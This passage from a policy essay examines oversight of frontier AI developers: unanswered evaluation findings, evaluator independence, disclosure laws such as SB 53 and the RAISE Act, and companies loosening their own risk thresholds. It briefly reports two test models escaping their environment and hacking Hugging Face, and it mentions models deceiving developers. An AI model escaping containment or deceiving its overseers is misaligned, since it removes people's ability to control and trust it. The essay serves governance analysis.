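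The researchers then selected 211 adverse findings that came from tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

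The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company would count as having done nothing if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. The true share of ignored findings could therefore be much lower. But an outsider who wants to know whether the residual risk has fallen can't rely on a fix that nobody has documented.

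The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up could help. Even a rule that companies must answer each serious finding in writing would help. A company could reply that the evaluator was wrong, and other experts could then judge its reasons.

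### What independence requires

Companies produce most of the evidence they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the evaluators that assessed their models.

An evaluator whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, because the company can hire somebody else next time. Charitable funding removes that pressure, but the study found that a small group of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the money, so a few funders' interests could determine which risks get attention. One solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the evaluators.

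Evaluators also need enough access to test the claim. Someone who can only send questions to the finished product can find ways past its filter, but can't tell what the model would do without the filter or whether the filter covers every conversation. Checking those things requires an unfiltered model and the company's records. Wider access takes up staff time and could expose trade secrets, though companies can limit both problems by appointing a liaison and having evaluators work on secure machines.

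Outsiders also need continued access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without renewing that access. Access is also only useful if evaluators produce evidence that others can rely on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem after leading companies had promised to give evaluators access.

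The right to publish is harder to settle, because some findings would help attackers. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, but it removed the majority of the most informative evidence from the November review. A fairer arrangement would let a company request removals on security grounds and have a neutral party rule on disputes. The evaluator could always publish its conclusion and say whether the removed evidence supported it.

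Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the field's independence. Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

### What the law requires

Several governments now require companies to share some of this information:

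| Law | In force | Serious incidents | Safety framework | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Published | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Published, as in California | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Published from 1 January 2028 | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
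| EU, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Part of the voluntary code | Not required, though the code calls for outside testing in many cases |

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives California's deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework duties as identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers the later start for Illinois's frameworks and audits, and a leaflet from Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists the state's reporting deadlines. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

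California's SB 53 also covers models before release. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months.

The incident rules have a serious gap. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

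New York's law might miss a similar case. According to IRMI, an insurance education company, the events in the law's definition include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit such deception. Rules like these give regulators the most information after a disaster, when the estimate is least useful. A hack that injures nobody may still be the best available evidence that a company has assumed too low a failure rate.

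### Holding companies to their own rules

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own framework and follow it, but doesn't set a standard of safety. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), it then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Each violation could cost the company up to $1 million. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had published assessments under its other framework.

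Outsiders noticed the missing tiers because the promise was specific. They would find it much harder to tell whether a company had kept a promise to "test thoroughly". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

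In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a policy think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. They think this suits a field where acting too early could lock in bad rules but waiting too long could leave people exposed. They found that California still had to decide basic questions, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. They also concluded that the state needs to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

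Their list of contributors shows how hard it is to find independent experts. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but a state that wants expert auditors will recruit from the same small group as the companies it regulates.

California has begun building a system of auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that would change this but are not yet law. They include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting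 and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### When the limit moves

A company can also avoid a difficult decision by changing the limit. Suppose its rule is "no release above seven steps out of ten", but volunteers using the next model average seven and a half, so the company raises the limit to eight.

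That could be an honest correction. The company chose seven steps because its experts thought that score meant a 1% chance of a group finishing the laboratory work. If a better trial showed that eight steps meant a 1% chance, the new rule would allow no more risk than the company had meant to accept. But raising the underlying limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 5,000 would double the risk the company accepts. A laboratory trial couldn't justify that change, and whoever set the original limit should have to approve it.

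If competitors have already passed seven steps, that isn't evidence that the old limit was mistaken either, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found clauses allowing exceptions of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged one developer to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

The timing of a change is another clue, because people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result. Anthropic reworded its threshold for faster AI research between February and August 2026, a period in which METR later thought the company had plausibly crossed that threshold. The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may discover that a definition is unclear only when it has to apply it.

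A longer history of corrections is more informative. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a limit too loose and sometimes too strict. If each were equally likely, five corrections would all loosen the limits only about 3% of the time. That pattern would be a good reason to ask whether the company was looking for both kinds of mistake.

SB 53 makes such a history easier to compile, because companies must publish changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. But a company could change a limit, release a model and explain the change nearly a month later. It would be safer to judge the current model by the old limit and apply a looser one only to the next model. If waiting would do serious harm, for example by delaying a medicine, the company could publish the model's results against both limits and ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception.
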